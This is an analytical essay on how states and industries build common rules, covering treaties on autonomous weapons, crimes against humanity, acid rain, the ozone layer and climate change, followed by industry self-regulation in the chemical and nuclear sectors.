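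In 2024 Mexico and the Gambia led a new resolution to open treaty negotiations. It had 98 co-sponsors, a majority of the 193 member states, so the sponsors could now win a vote even if every other state voted no. Russia still twice rejected a weaker compromise from the committee's chair. On 22 November, the last day of the session, delegates arrived expecting their first substantive vote in 20 years. Russia then offered to talk again, and a few hours later withdrew amendments that would have blocked negotiations.

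Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group that supports the treaty, gives most of the credit to the number and regional variety of the co-sponsors. In return for giving way, Russia won a year's delay and wording that it hopes to use to make the experts' draft less central to the negotiations. It dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it.

States are due to hold preparatory sessions in 2026 and 2027, then negotiate for three weeks in 2028 and three more in 2029. If they keep to this timetable, they will finish ten years after the experts did. Avoiding a vote delayed the sponsors by a year in 2022 and another in 2024, but it kept China and Russia in the process.

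### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Members of the CCW, where the attempt to ban landmines had failed, began discussing these weapons in 2014. At their 2021 review conference, Russia and the United States rejected binding rules and argued for a code of conduct, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. Campaigners wanted to move to another forum. Fortune (2021) reported that a ban negotiated elsewhere could also cover police use, which is outside the CCW's remit.

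Governments took the issue to a second forum without leaving the original one. In 2022, 70 of them delivered a joint statement in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, and the first resolution followed a year later.

| Assembly vote | Yes | No | Abstain | Next step in the resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report by the UN Secretary-General |
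| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Informal talks in New York, open to every state |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | CCW members to finish a draft, with a view to later negotiation |

None of these steps required anyone to negotiate. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the sponsors left out a mandate for treaty talks in 2024 because a few states, notably the United States, strongly opposed one. The 2025 text did not renew the New York talks, which 96 states had attended. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) calls that text a "modest approach".

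Softening the text did not secure the great powers' support. Russia voted no in 2024, and China abstained. Electe's *The Treaty That Explains Everything* reports that the United States supported the first two resolutions but opposed the third, along with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Ukraine abstained in 2024, as did Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which decided the next year to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Governments that fear a Russian attack were evidently wary of new limits on weapons.

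Fewer states agree as the request becomes more demanding. In October 2026, 163 states voted for the First Committee's latest resolution. Two months earlier, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) had counted 130 that favoured a legally binding instrument. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that only 76, though a record number, said they were ready to start negotiating one.

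The CCW's expert group finished a draft set of elements for an agreement on AI weapons in September 2026. Russia and the United States insisted on changes, and the final version dropped references to the weapons' design and development, to ethics, and to predictability and reliability. It kept the principle that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to turn these elements into a binding protocol (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*).

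The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a treaty on autonomous weapons, but with a two-year mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. The experts can recommend whether the result should be binding, so a treaty remains possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement". Campaigners saw it as another delay, and the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that they blamed Russia and the United States.

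Diplomats gave the Guardian a somewhat different account, which RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* summarises. They said Russia deliberately dragged out the talks, while the American delegation looked for a statement everyone could accept. The United States told the conference that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control over autonomous weapons, but it did not want a binding treaty. South Korea, Japan and Turkey were among the other countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. China, Iran and Ukraine, which all abstained in 2024, supported a new protocol or were open to one.

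Supporters could use Article 8 of the CCW to start negotiations despite the deadlock, but they might be unable to finish them. Article 8 lets a majority of the CCW's 128 members, or 65 states, call a conference to negotiate a protocol. Of the 76 states ready to negotiate, 70 are members, which is enough to call one. However, Article 8 also provides for states to adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980.

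The alternative is to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Robert in den Bosch, the chair of the expert talks, warned in March 2026 that some countries might do this if the CCW could not agree, as Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. He described a breakaway treaty as a risk, but the core group on landmines had planned one.

### Why the same methods gave different results

Moving negotiations to a new forum removes a state's veto, but the state that used it often stays out of the resulting treaty. How much that matters depends on what the treaty does for the states that join. A mine ban saves lives in Cambodia or Angola whether or not Russia joins. Members of a treaty on crimes against humanity could extradite suspects to one another even if some powers stayed out. A nuclear ban does much less without the nine nuclear-armed states. A ban on autonomous weapons would fall somewhere in between,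 because members could keep such weapons away from their own police and armies but would still face them in the hands of others.

Supporters have also used the General Assembly to overcome a veto when they wanted to keep most major states involved. In 2013, after two consensus-based conferences had failed to agree on an Arms Trade Treaty, they took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by vote. The sponsors of the crimes-against-humanity resolution could threaten a vote without leaving their committee. That threat was credible only because they had first gathered so many co-sponsors.

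When participants select themselves, those who attend already agree on the aim. Canada arranged this deliberately in 1996. In 2017 the nuclear powers brought it about by boycotting the talks, which left the drafting to their critics. In Geneva, Russia and the United States took part throughout and could weaken the draft line by line without promising to accept the final text. It is hard to see what the supporters gained from those concessions.

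Deadlines worked when the people who set them controlled the process. Axworthy had a venue, a date for the signing and 50 governments that had already endorsed a ban. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called in 2023 for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but the states negotiating in Geneva had no obligation to meet his date, and they missed it. The dates for negotiating a treaty on crimes against humanity are firmer because the Assembly adopted them, though states can meet on time and still fail to agree.

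Campaigners took part in all four efforts. They can supply small delegations with research and draft language, track each government's position and embarrass those that go back on it. The campaigns against landmines and nuclear weapons won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997 and 2017. Stop Killer Robots has more than 250 member groups in 70 countries, so a lack of campaigning does not explain why there is no treaty on autonomous weapons.

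### Norm cascades

The best-known account of how such efforts spread is Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), which divides the life of a norm, or shared standard of proper behaviour, into three stages. In the first, campaigners and a few governments try to persuade others that something is wrong. Once enough states agree, others follow quickly in a "norm cascade", often without much pressure at home, because they care about their reputation and want to belong. In the last stage, governments take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

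Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a cascade rarely starts before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. Which states adopt it also matters. Some are critical because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them, and others carry unusual moral authority, as South Africa did under Nelson Mandela. Landmines are one of their main examples. About 60 states, roughly a third, supported a ban by May 1997. France and Britain, which had both produced mines, backed the treaty in the middle of that year, and more than 120 states signed it in December.

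When support reached the one-third mark depends heavily on what counts as support. In December 1996, five months before the supposed tipping point, 156 states voted in the General Assembly to pursue a ban. The cascade came before the negotiations began if that vote counts, but after the signing if only ratification does.

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, with mixed results. Support for the humanitarian statements rose from 34 states in October 2012 to 80 in April 2013, passing a third of UN members, and reached 125 within another six months. That looks very much like a cascade. But the ban treaty passed a third of UN members in 2022 and has grown very slowly since, whereas the Mine Ban Treaty had more than 100 members within three years of its signing. Finnemore and Sikkink could reasonably explain the difference by the absence of any critical state, but that would mean the one-third figure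 predicts little by itself.

The jump from eight to 86 co-sponsors in 2022 also looks like a cascade, but reputation was only part of the reason it mattered. Russia gave way when it faced defeat in a vote, without coming to share the sponsors' view. With autonomous weapons, support rose from 70 states in a joint statement to 152 in a resolution in little over a year, then levelled off, while far fewer states were ready to negotiate. A rapid rise in signatures may therefore show only that signing required little of states.

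The withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty suggest that governments may not reach the last stage, in which they take a ban for granted, even after long membership. By 2025 the ban had been in force for 26 years, and Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had been members for at least 20, but their governments still reconsidered it under threat. None of the five withdrawing states has reconsidered its membership of the conventions banning chemical and biological weapons, which Russia has joined.

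## Do agreements designed to be tightened get tighter?

The states that wanted to ban landmines and nuclear weapons put the whole ban into the first treaty. Environmental negotiators usually start instead with a framework convention, which sets up meetings and research but requires no cuts in pollution, and add protocols with cuts later. Agreements on sulphur, the ozone layer and the climate all began this way, and governments have since promised more in all three. It is harder to tell whether they polluted less than they would have without the agreements.

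### Sulphur and the scoreboard

Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, which comes down as acid rain, often in another country. Norway and Sweden complained for much of the 1970s that foreign sulphur, much of it British and German, was killing the fish in their lakes. In 1979 more than 30 governments in Europe and North America signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution. They agreed to try to reduce such pollution as far as possible, but set no numerical targets or deadlines.

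West Germany opposed cuts until its own forests seemed to be dying. Press coverage of the damage turned public opinion across Europe in favour of cuts, according to E-International Relations' *Climate Change*, and in spring 1983 the Nordic countries proposed a limit on sulphur emissions. Some governments would not accept one, so ten that would met in Ottawa in March 1984 and pledged to cut their emissions by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. In July 1985, 21 governments signed a protocol in Helsinki that made the 30% cut legally binding but did not increase it. Britain, Poland and the United States did not sign.

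Levy (1993), in *European acid rain*, called this method "tote-board diplomacy", after the racecourse display that shows how much people have bet on each horse. The 30% figure had little scientific basis, but it was the same for everybody, so anyone could see who had promised it and who hadn't. Governments that already planned to cut could sign early and get the credit with little extra effort. The rest had to explain themselves to their neighbours and voters. Levy thought this pressure had pushed some governments further than they would otherwise have gone.

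Britain, which campaigners called "the dirty man of Europe", may have been embarrassed into making a commitment. It never joined the 1985 protocol, but in 1994 it signed the next one and promised to cut its sulphur emissions by 80% by 2010. By the time it signed, however, its newly privatised electricity companies were replacing coal with cheaper gas, which would have reduced emissions anyway.

Every member of the 1985 protocol met the 30% target, but this is weaker evidence of the protocol's effect than it seems, because countries that already expected to cut their emissions were more likely to join. France, one of the original ten, was already replacing oil and coal with nuclear power stations planned after the 1973 oil crisis. In an invented example, if members cut their emissions by 45% and non-members by 20%, the protocol seems to have added 25 percentage points. But if the members would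 have cut theirs by 43% without it, it added only two.

Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, objected that earlier studies had treated ratification as if it happened at random. Members' emissions had fallen, but Ringquist and Kostadinova found no clear effect from the protocol once they corrected for the kinds of country that chose to ratify.

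Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, reached the opposite conclusion with a different method. The study compared each member with a "synthetic" country, a weighted mix of other countries whose combined emissions had followed the same path as the member's before the protocol. The gap between their emissions afterwards is an estimate of the protocol's effect. Isaksen found sizeable cuts from the sulphur protocol and from two later ones on nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds.

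Both methods can misestimate the protocol's effect. If public comparison also shamed countries that had not signed, as Levy's account suggests, then those countries cut emissions more than they otherwise would have, and comparing members with them understates the effect. A synthetic France can match the real France's past emissions without accounting for the nuclear power stations France was about to open, which would overstate the effect. A modest effect seems more likely than none, but the evidence is inconclusive.

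The members later promised more. For the second sulphur protocol, in 1994, scientists had mapped how much sulphur each area could absorb without visible damage, and negotiators looked for the cheapest set of national cuts that would move Europe towards those levels. Patt's *Transboundary Air Pollution* describes how Germany promised a cut of 87% and Greece only 4%. A single figure had made promises easy to compare in 1984, but a figure low enough for Greece would have required almost nothing of Germany. Germany's promise was also easier to keep than it looked, because much of East Germany's coal-burning industry had just closed.

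### Easy promises

The argument about sulphur is part of a larger one about treaties. In the early 1990s, legal scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes pointed out that states keep most of their treaties, although hardly anyone punishes them for breaches. They blamed breaches mainly on vague wording, a lack of money or staff, and unexpected economic changes, and so concluded that treaties needed advice and assistance more than penalties.

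Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied with a story about school orchestras in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). A school board member counts the wrong notes at 30 concerts and finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes than the others. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras that rehearsed less may have chosen easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to write, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break.

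Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. By that measure, a promise to halve pollution is shallow if the factories were closing anyway.

A model of two countries supports the argument that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Both countries charge tariffs of 100% and consider a treaty to lower them. As the promised cut gets larger, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. Two rounds of retaliation are enough to protect a cut of 5%, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%.

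Downs and colleagues give oil tankers as a real example. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged at least three times the legal amount. Governments then required separate tanks for ballast water. Ports could turn away a ship without the right certificate or detain it, and detention cost the owner about $20,000 a day. Nearly all owners complied. Better information also helped, because inspectors could check a tank far more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues accept this, but doubt that information would have been enough without the threat of detention.

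One good reply from their critics is that a low compliance rate can be as misleading as a high one. In *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, Raustiala (2000) distinguishes keeping a rule from changing behaviour. A demanding rule that many states narrowly fail to meet may reduce pollution more than an easy one they all keep.

The other reply is that a shallow promise can be worthwhile if it makes the next one easier. Downs and colleagues concede much of this. They write that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They object only that nobody knows how to cause such changes on purpose. The ozone treaty is probably the best example of governments causing them deliberately.

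### How the ozone treaty became a ban

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, once cooled refrigerators, filled aerosol cans and cleaned circuit boards. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, showed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In the 1985 Vienna Convention, governments promised only research and cooperation. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1987, 24 governments and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, and its members have been tightening it ever since.

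| Meeting | Main new requirement |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve CFCs by about 1998 and freeze halons, used in fire extinguishers |
| London, 1990 | End CFCs and halons by 2000, and add two solvents |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End CFCs by 1996 and halons by 1994; end HCFCs by 2030; freeze methyl bromide, a pesticide |
| Vienna, 1995 | End methyl bromide by 2010 |
| Montreal, 1997 | End methyl bromide by 2005 |
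| Beijing, 1999 | Limit the production of HCFCs as well as their use; end another chemical, bromochloromethane |
| Montreal, 2007 | Poorer countries end HCFCs by 2030 instead of 2040 |
| Kigali, 2016 | Richer countries cut HFCs by 85% by 2036, most poorer ones by 80% by 2045 |

These dates are for richer countries, except in the last two rows. Poorer countries had longer, and had to end CFCs by 2010. HCFCs and HFCs replaced CFCs. HCFCs do less damage to the ozone layer and HFCs do none, but both trap heat, so the Kigali amendment is really a climate agreement.

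Substitutes made it affordable to tighten the treaty. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had cut back its research on alternatives around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely and CFCs were cheap. A treaty that would halve the supply guaranteed buyers for a replacement. In March 1988, after new scientific evidence of ozone loss, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Two years later governments agreed to phase them out completely. Hale's catalytic cooperation relies on costs falling over time, and here the initial commitment to halve the supply helped to lower them. DuPont and its competitors also expected to sell the replacements, so they had less reason to fight a faster ban.

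The treaty also made it expensive to stay out. In 1990, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and they later stopped importing non-members' refrigerators and other goods that contained CFCs. They could make an exception for a country that met the treaty's limits without joining. Each new member therefore reduced the market open to the countries still outside, which is the kind of pressure that Heal and Kunreuther's tipping model depends on.

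China and India stayed out at first. They wanted to give hundreds of millions of people refrigerators and saw no reason to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 the richer members set up a fund to cover the extra cost of switching chemicals. They promised $160 million over three years, with up to $80 million more if countries like China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

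Finally, members can speed up the timetable for any chemical the treaty already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer members. The new timetable binds every member without further ratification. Members have never needed to vote, perhaps because a government that objected knew it could be outvoted. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

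Downs and colleagues consider the Montreal Protocol shallow. They cite research by James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that it formalized cuts polluters were already prepared to make, and they add that most of the cuts came before ratification. That last claim is doubtful, because world production of the two most common CFCs was close to its record in 1987 and 1988 and fell steeply after the treaty took effect in January 1989.

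Their argument about motives is stronger. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the first round of cuts would cost the country $21 billion and yield about $3.6 trillion in benefits by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States cut alone, it would still gain about $1.4 trillion. These figures support Barrett's view that industrial countries would have acted without a treaty.

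That argument fits the founders much better than it fits China and India, which joined only after they were offered money. The ban also required more than some companies would have done anyway, since they kept making a banned chemical in secret. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

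### The five-year cycle in Paris

Governments tried a similar design for climate change. They signed a framework convention in 1992 and gave richer countries binding targets in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada left when it was about to miss its target. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each government writes its own pledge.

Each member has to submit a new pledge every five years and report on its progress every two. Every five years, members also review their combined progress in a "global stocktake", and they are supposed to use the results when they write their next pledges. The first stocktake was in 2023 and the next is due in 2028, although National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030* reports doubts that the main scientific assessment will be ready for it. The treaty provides for each pledge to go further than the last,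 which gives governments a reason to pledge less at first. They must submit a pledge but face no penalty for failing to meet it.

Smaller states helped create the cycle. During 2015 Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, quietly assembled the High Ambition Coalition. By the end of the Paris conference it included the European Union, the United States and many African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. The coalition pushed for five-year reviews, common reporting rules and a mention of 1.5°C. Low-lying island states had asked for the 1.5°C limit for years, while larger states preferred 2°C. The final text commits governments to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to stop at 1.5°C.

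The islands also won a separate article on damage caused by climate change. In exchange, they had to accept a statement that the article provides no basis for liability or compensation.

The 1.5°C goal has had more influence than its cautious wording suggests. Governments asked the UN's climate scientists what meeting it would require, and in 2018 the scientists answered that carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach net zero by about 2050. Many governments and companies then adopted 2050 as their own target. But the treaty's members share the goal collectively, so no single government breaks the treaty if the world misses it.

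### What the pledges add

Countries were slow to submit their third round of pledges, which set targets for 2035. By the end of September 2025, only 60 of the 193 parties had submitted or announced a new target, although those 60 produced about 63% of emissions, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. China, the largest emitter, promised to cut its emissions by 7–10% from their peak. This was its first promise of an absolute cut in all greenhouse gases, though many analysts thought it could easily do more.

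Each year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates how much warming to expect. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives UNEP's figures from October 2026.

| What governments do | Expected warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Continue with current policies | 2.8°C |
| Meet their pledges | 2.6°C |
| Meet their pledges and their net-zero targets | 2.1°C |

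Even if governments meet their pledges, emissions in 2035 will be only 11–15% lower than in 2025. The path that comes closest to 1.5°C requires a 45% cut, and warming would still peak at 1.7–1.8°C.

On these figures, the current pledges would reduce warming by only 0.2°C more than existing policies. Downs and colleagues would expect so small a reduction from a treaty without enforcement. But this 0.2°C difference leaves out any policies that governments adopted because of earlier pledges, so it is not a full measure of what the treaty has achieved.

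A longer comparison is more favourable. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, UNEP expected 3–3.5°C of warming, as Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* notes. But much of the improvement is due to cheaper technology. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) reports that solar power has grown seven times faster since 2015 than forecasters expected, and some of the subsidies that made it cheap came before Paris. Isaksen built a synthetic comparison for sulphur out of countries that stayed outside, but nobody can do the same for Paris because nearly every country joined.

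The warming estimates have also started to get worse. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) put expected warming with pledges at 2.3–2.5°C. The estimate has since risen to 2.6°C, which UNEP's Anne Olhoff attributes to the American withdrawal and upward revisions of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). The United States first left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021, and left again in January 2026. Its emissions rose more in 2025 than those of any other country.

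The gap between what governments had pledged and what their policies would deliver appeared to shrink, largely because the American exit led UNEP to stop counting the country's pledge, which current policies were far from meeting.

In November 2026 the members could not even agree to repeat their 2023 conference's call for a transition away from fossil fuels. The draft statement at the 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey, did not mention fossil fuels, and the European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that refused to accept it, as Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports. The conference ended without an overall agreement.

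Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union for threatening to walk out over a text that many developing countries would have accepted. They write for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. In both accounts, the vetoes came from governments that wanted a stronger text. Members also failed to agree on guidance about what future pledges should contain. That guidance might have made the pledges easier to compare.

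### Vanuatu goes to court

Some smaller states were already looking for a way to strengthen the Paris promises without renegotiating them. In 2019, 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific in Vanuatu began asking Pacific governments to take climate change to the International Court of Justice. Vanuatu, a country of about 300,000 people, took up the idea in 2021 and spent 18 months gathering support, according to Health Policy Watch's *UN backs landmark ICJ climate crisis ruling defying US and petrostates*.

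Vanuatu sought an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice through the UN General Assembly rather than suing another state. An advisory opinion explains the law without binding any state, and a request for legal advice is hard to vote against. The Assembly made the request without a vote in March 2023. Ninety-six states and 11 international organisations took part in the case, the most in the court's history.

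In July 2025 the judges unanimously went further than many campaigners had expected. They said that states have a legal duty to protect the climate and may be responsible for the harm if they fail. They also limited the freedom governments thought they had under the Paris Agreement. Each pledge has to reflect the most a country can do and be more demanding than the last. Some of these duties come from customary law, so they apply to the United States even though it has left the treaty.

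Vanuatu then asked the Assembly to endorse the opinion. The Vanuatu Prime Minister's Office's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution On ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) lists twelve other states that joined it in a core group, including Barbados, Kenya, the Netherlands, the Philippines and Singapore. The Jordan Times' *UN members reinforce nations' climate change obligations* (2026) reports that the United States tried to weaken or stop the resolution, and that the sponsors softened it under pressure from large emitters. The Assembly rejected two further amendments and adopted the text on 20 May 2026.

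The vote was 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions. SDG News' *Climate Governance Is Expanding* (2026) lists the eight opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. Nobody had asked for a vote in 2023, so the campaign had lost some support in moving from a question to an answer. Climate Rights International (2026), a campaign group, saw the softened resolution as evidence that large emitters were still resisting any process that could lead to compensation.

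The opinion did not prevent the failure in Antalya six months later. It is most likely to have an effect in national courts, where judges can cite it as a statement of existing law and order governments to act. Campaigners had won such cases before, notably in the Netherlands in 2019, so the opinion strengthens a method that has sometimes worked.

### Why ozone was different

The ozone negotiators had an easier problem. A few dozen companies made nearly all the CFCs, so governments could regulate production at a small number of factories. Carbon dioxide comes from power stations, cars, steelworks and farms in every country. DuPont could replace CFCs with another product it made, while Saudi Arabia has no comparable substitute for its oil. Many governments therefore have a reason to block faster cuts even when clean energy is cheap.

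But the ozone treaty's design also mattered, because it changed what each government stood to gain or lose. Its trade rules penalized countries that stayed out, and its fund rewarded those that joined. The 1985 sulphur protocol had no such rules or fund. Its members relied on embarrassment to keep each other cutting emissions, though each also had some reason to cut for its own sake, because much of the sulphur fell on the country that released it. That may have been enough for sulphur. Embarrassment does less to cut greenhouse gas emissions, because nearly all the benefit of a country's cuts goes to other people.

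Climate negotiators can offer poorer countries money, though far less than those countries say they need, but they have no rule restricting trade with countries that stay out. The European Union has begun charging importers for the carbon released in making steel, cement and some other goods. This charge could have some of the effect on climate cooperation that the CFC trade ban had on ozone cooperation, but the EU imposed it alone, and many developing countries oppose it as protectionism. The ozone treaty included its trade ban from the start, so every country that joined had agreed to it.

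The two treaties also differ in how they handle a reluctant member. Governments have never agreed on a voting rule for the UN climate talks, so they work by consensus, and unfinished items move to the next year's agenda. The ozone treaty's members adopted a rule that let them outvote an objector in 1987, when the treaty was small and required only a 50% cut. Adding that rule later would have been much harder, once governments knew which of them it would be used against.

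## How have rival companies built common rules in other industries?

Governments wrote the ozone rules, and companies such as DuPont adapted to them. In other industries, companies have written common rules themselves, usually after an accident or a campaign damaged the whole industry's reputation. Four of these efforts are well enough documented to compare: a code for chemical companies, an institute that inspects American nuclear plants, and two agreements among banks.

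### What changes when the members are competitors

Outsiders usually have more power over a company than over a state, because a company's customers, investors and insurers can take their business elsewhere. Holtmaat, Adolph and Prakash (2019) argue in *The Global Diffusion of Environmental Clubs* that pressure from importing countries helped spread the chemical industry's code around the world.

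Companies also suffer for their rivals' mistakes. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Even a careful company therefore had reason to worry about how its competitors ran their plants. Jennifer Nash finds that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and the government distrust.

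A shared reputation is an awkward basis for a safety code. Fishermen who take too many fish soon have fewer to catch, but a chemical company that pollutes may lose nothing unless people notice. Its trade association can therefore help members by improving public opinion without reducing pollution.

In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) lists free riding and two other problems. The worst companies may be the most eager to join, because membership makes them look like the rest (adverse selection). Once a company has joined, it may do less than it promised if nobody can tell (moral hazard).

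Penalties would help with all three, but competition law limits them. Rivals that agree to restrict output or shut a company out of a market may be breaking the law even if they mean well, so a trade association that punishes a member risks a lawsuit. Rival AI developers would face similar legal questions if they agreed to slow down.

### A chemical code without penalties

Canada's chemical industry launched the first version of the Responsible Care code in 1985, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1989. Members had to follow more than 100 management practices, but the code set no limits on pollution. Using less office paper could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste. Each member graded its own progress every year. One of the association's board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it. The association could expel a member for persistent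 failure, but by 2000 it had never done so.

King and Lenox tested the code on 3,606 American plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, using the emissions that plants had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. For each plant they multiplied the pounds of each chemical released, e, by a weight for its toxicity, w, and added up the results:

E = Σ (w × e)

Each chemical's weight is one divided by the smallest accidental spill, in pounds, that requires emergency action. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. King and Lenox then compared each plant's emissions with their estimate of what a plant of the same size in the same branch of the industry would normally release.

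Large companies, well-known companies, and companies that polluted more than similar ones were more likely to be members. After 1990, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. In a stricter comparison, which depends on companies that joined or left during the period, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence that membership did not help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

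The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it, much as the sulphur protocol may have embarrassed governments that did not sign. Another possibility they mention is that members reported their emissions more accurately, which made them look dirtier by comparison.

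Economists who later studied about 3,300 plants from 1988 to 2001 estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But in a companion study, they estimated that membership prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, depending on the method. Both results could be right, because an explosion harms a company much more than routine emissions do. It wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, so members had a reason to prevent accidents even though nobody was going to expel them.

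The association responded to the criticism. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an official of the programme pointed to a new management system and a security programme that outsiders would verify. According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, from 2005 members had to let outside certifiers check their headquarters and plants and publish data on their performance. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the industry had also designed a system for disciplining members and that the changes seemed to be working.

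Later studies of certification are less encouraging. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 member and non-member plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no discernible effect on accidents either. This is likely because the certifiers checked whether a company had the right management system, and a company can have one without polluting less.

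### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the American nuclear industry had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its plants. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because each operator's future depended on the worst-run plant in the country.

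*Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the US commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes the inspections. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. A team had about 20 people. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. The team spent two weeks at the plant and several more preparing and writing up its findings.

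INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut the plant, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At dinner afterwards, INPO publicly congratulated the plants that got a 1 and did not mention the others.

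The operators also jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants and charges less to insure plants with good grades. An operator that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, or risk losing its cover. No operator had tried this by 2011.

Federal authority seems to have mattered a good deal to INPO's success, although Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) plays down that authority and penalties, and credits the chief executives' involvement and the frank, private reviews. The best-known test of INPO's influence was at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where its inspectors reported serious problems from December 1984 and some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and inspected again, but the plant did not improve enough. It took an order from the US Nuclear Regulatory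 Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, to shut the plant down in 1987. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and this criticism helped to remove several top executives.

This arrangement still exists. INPO has 22 members and a budget of about $110 million, according to its own account in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). It can suspend a member that refuses to act. If it learns that an operator has broken federal rules, it must make sure the NRC is informed.

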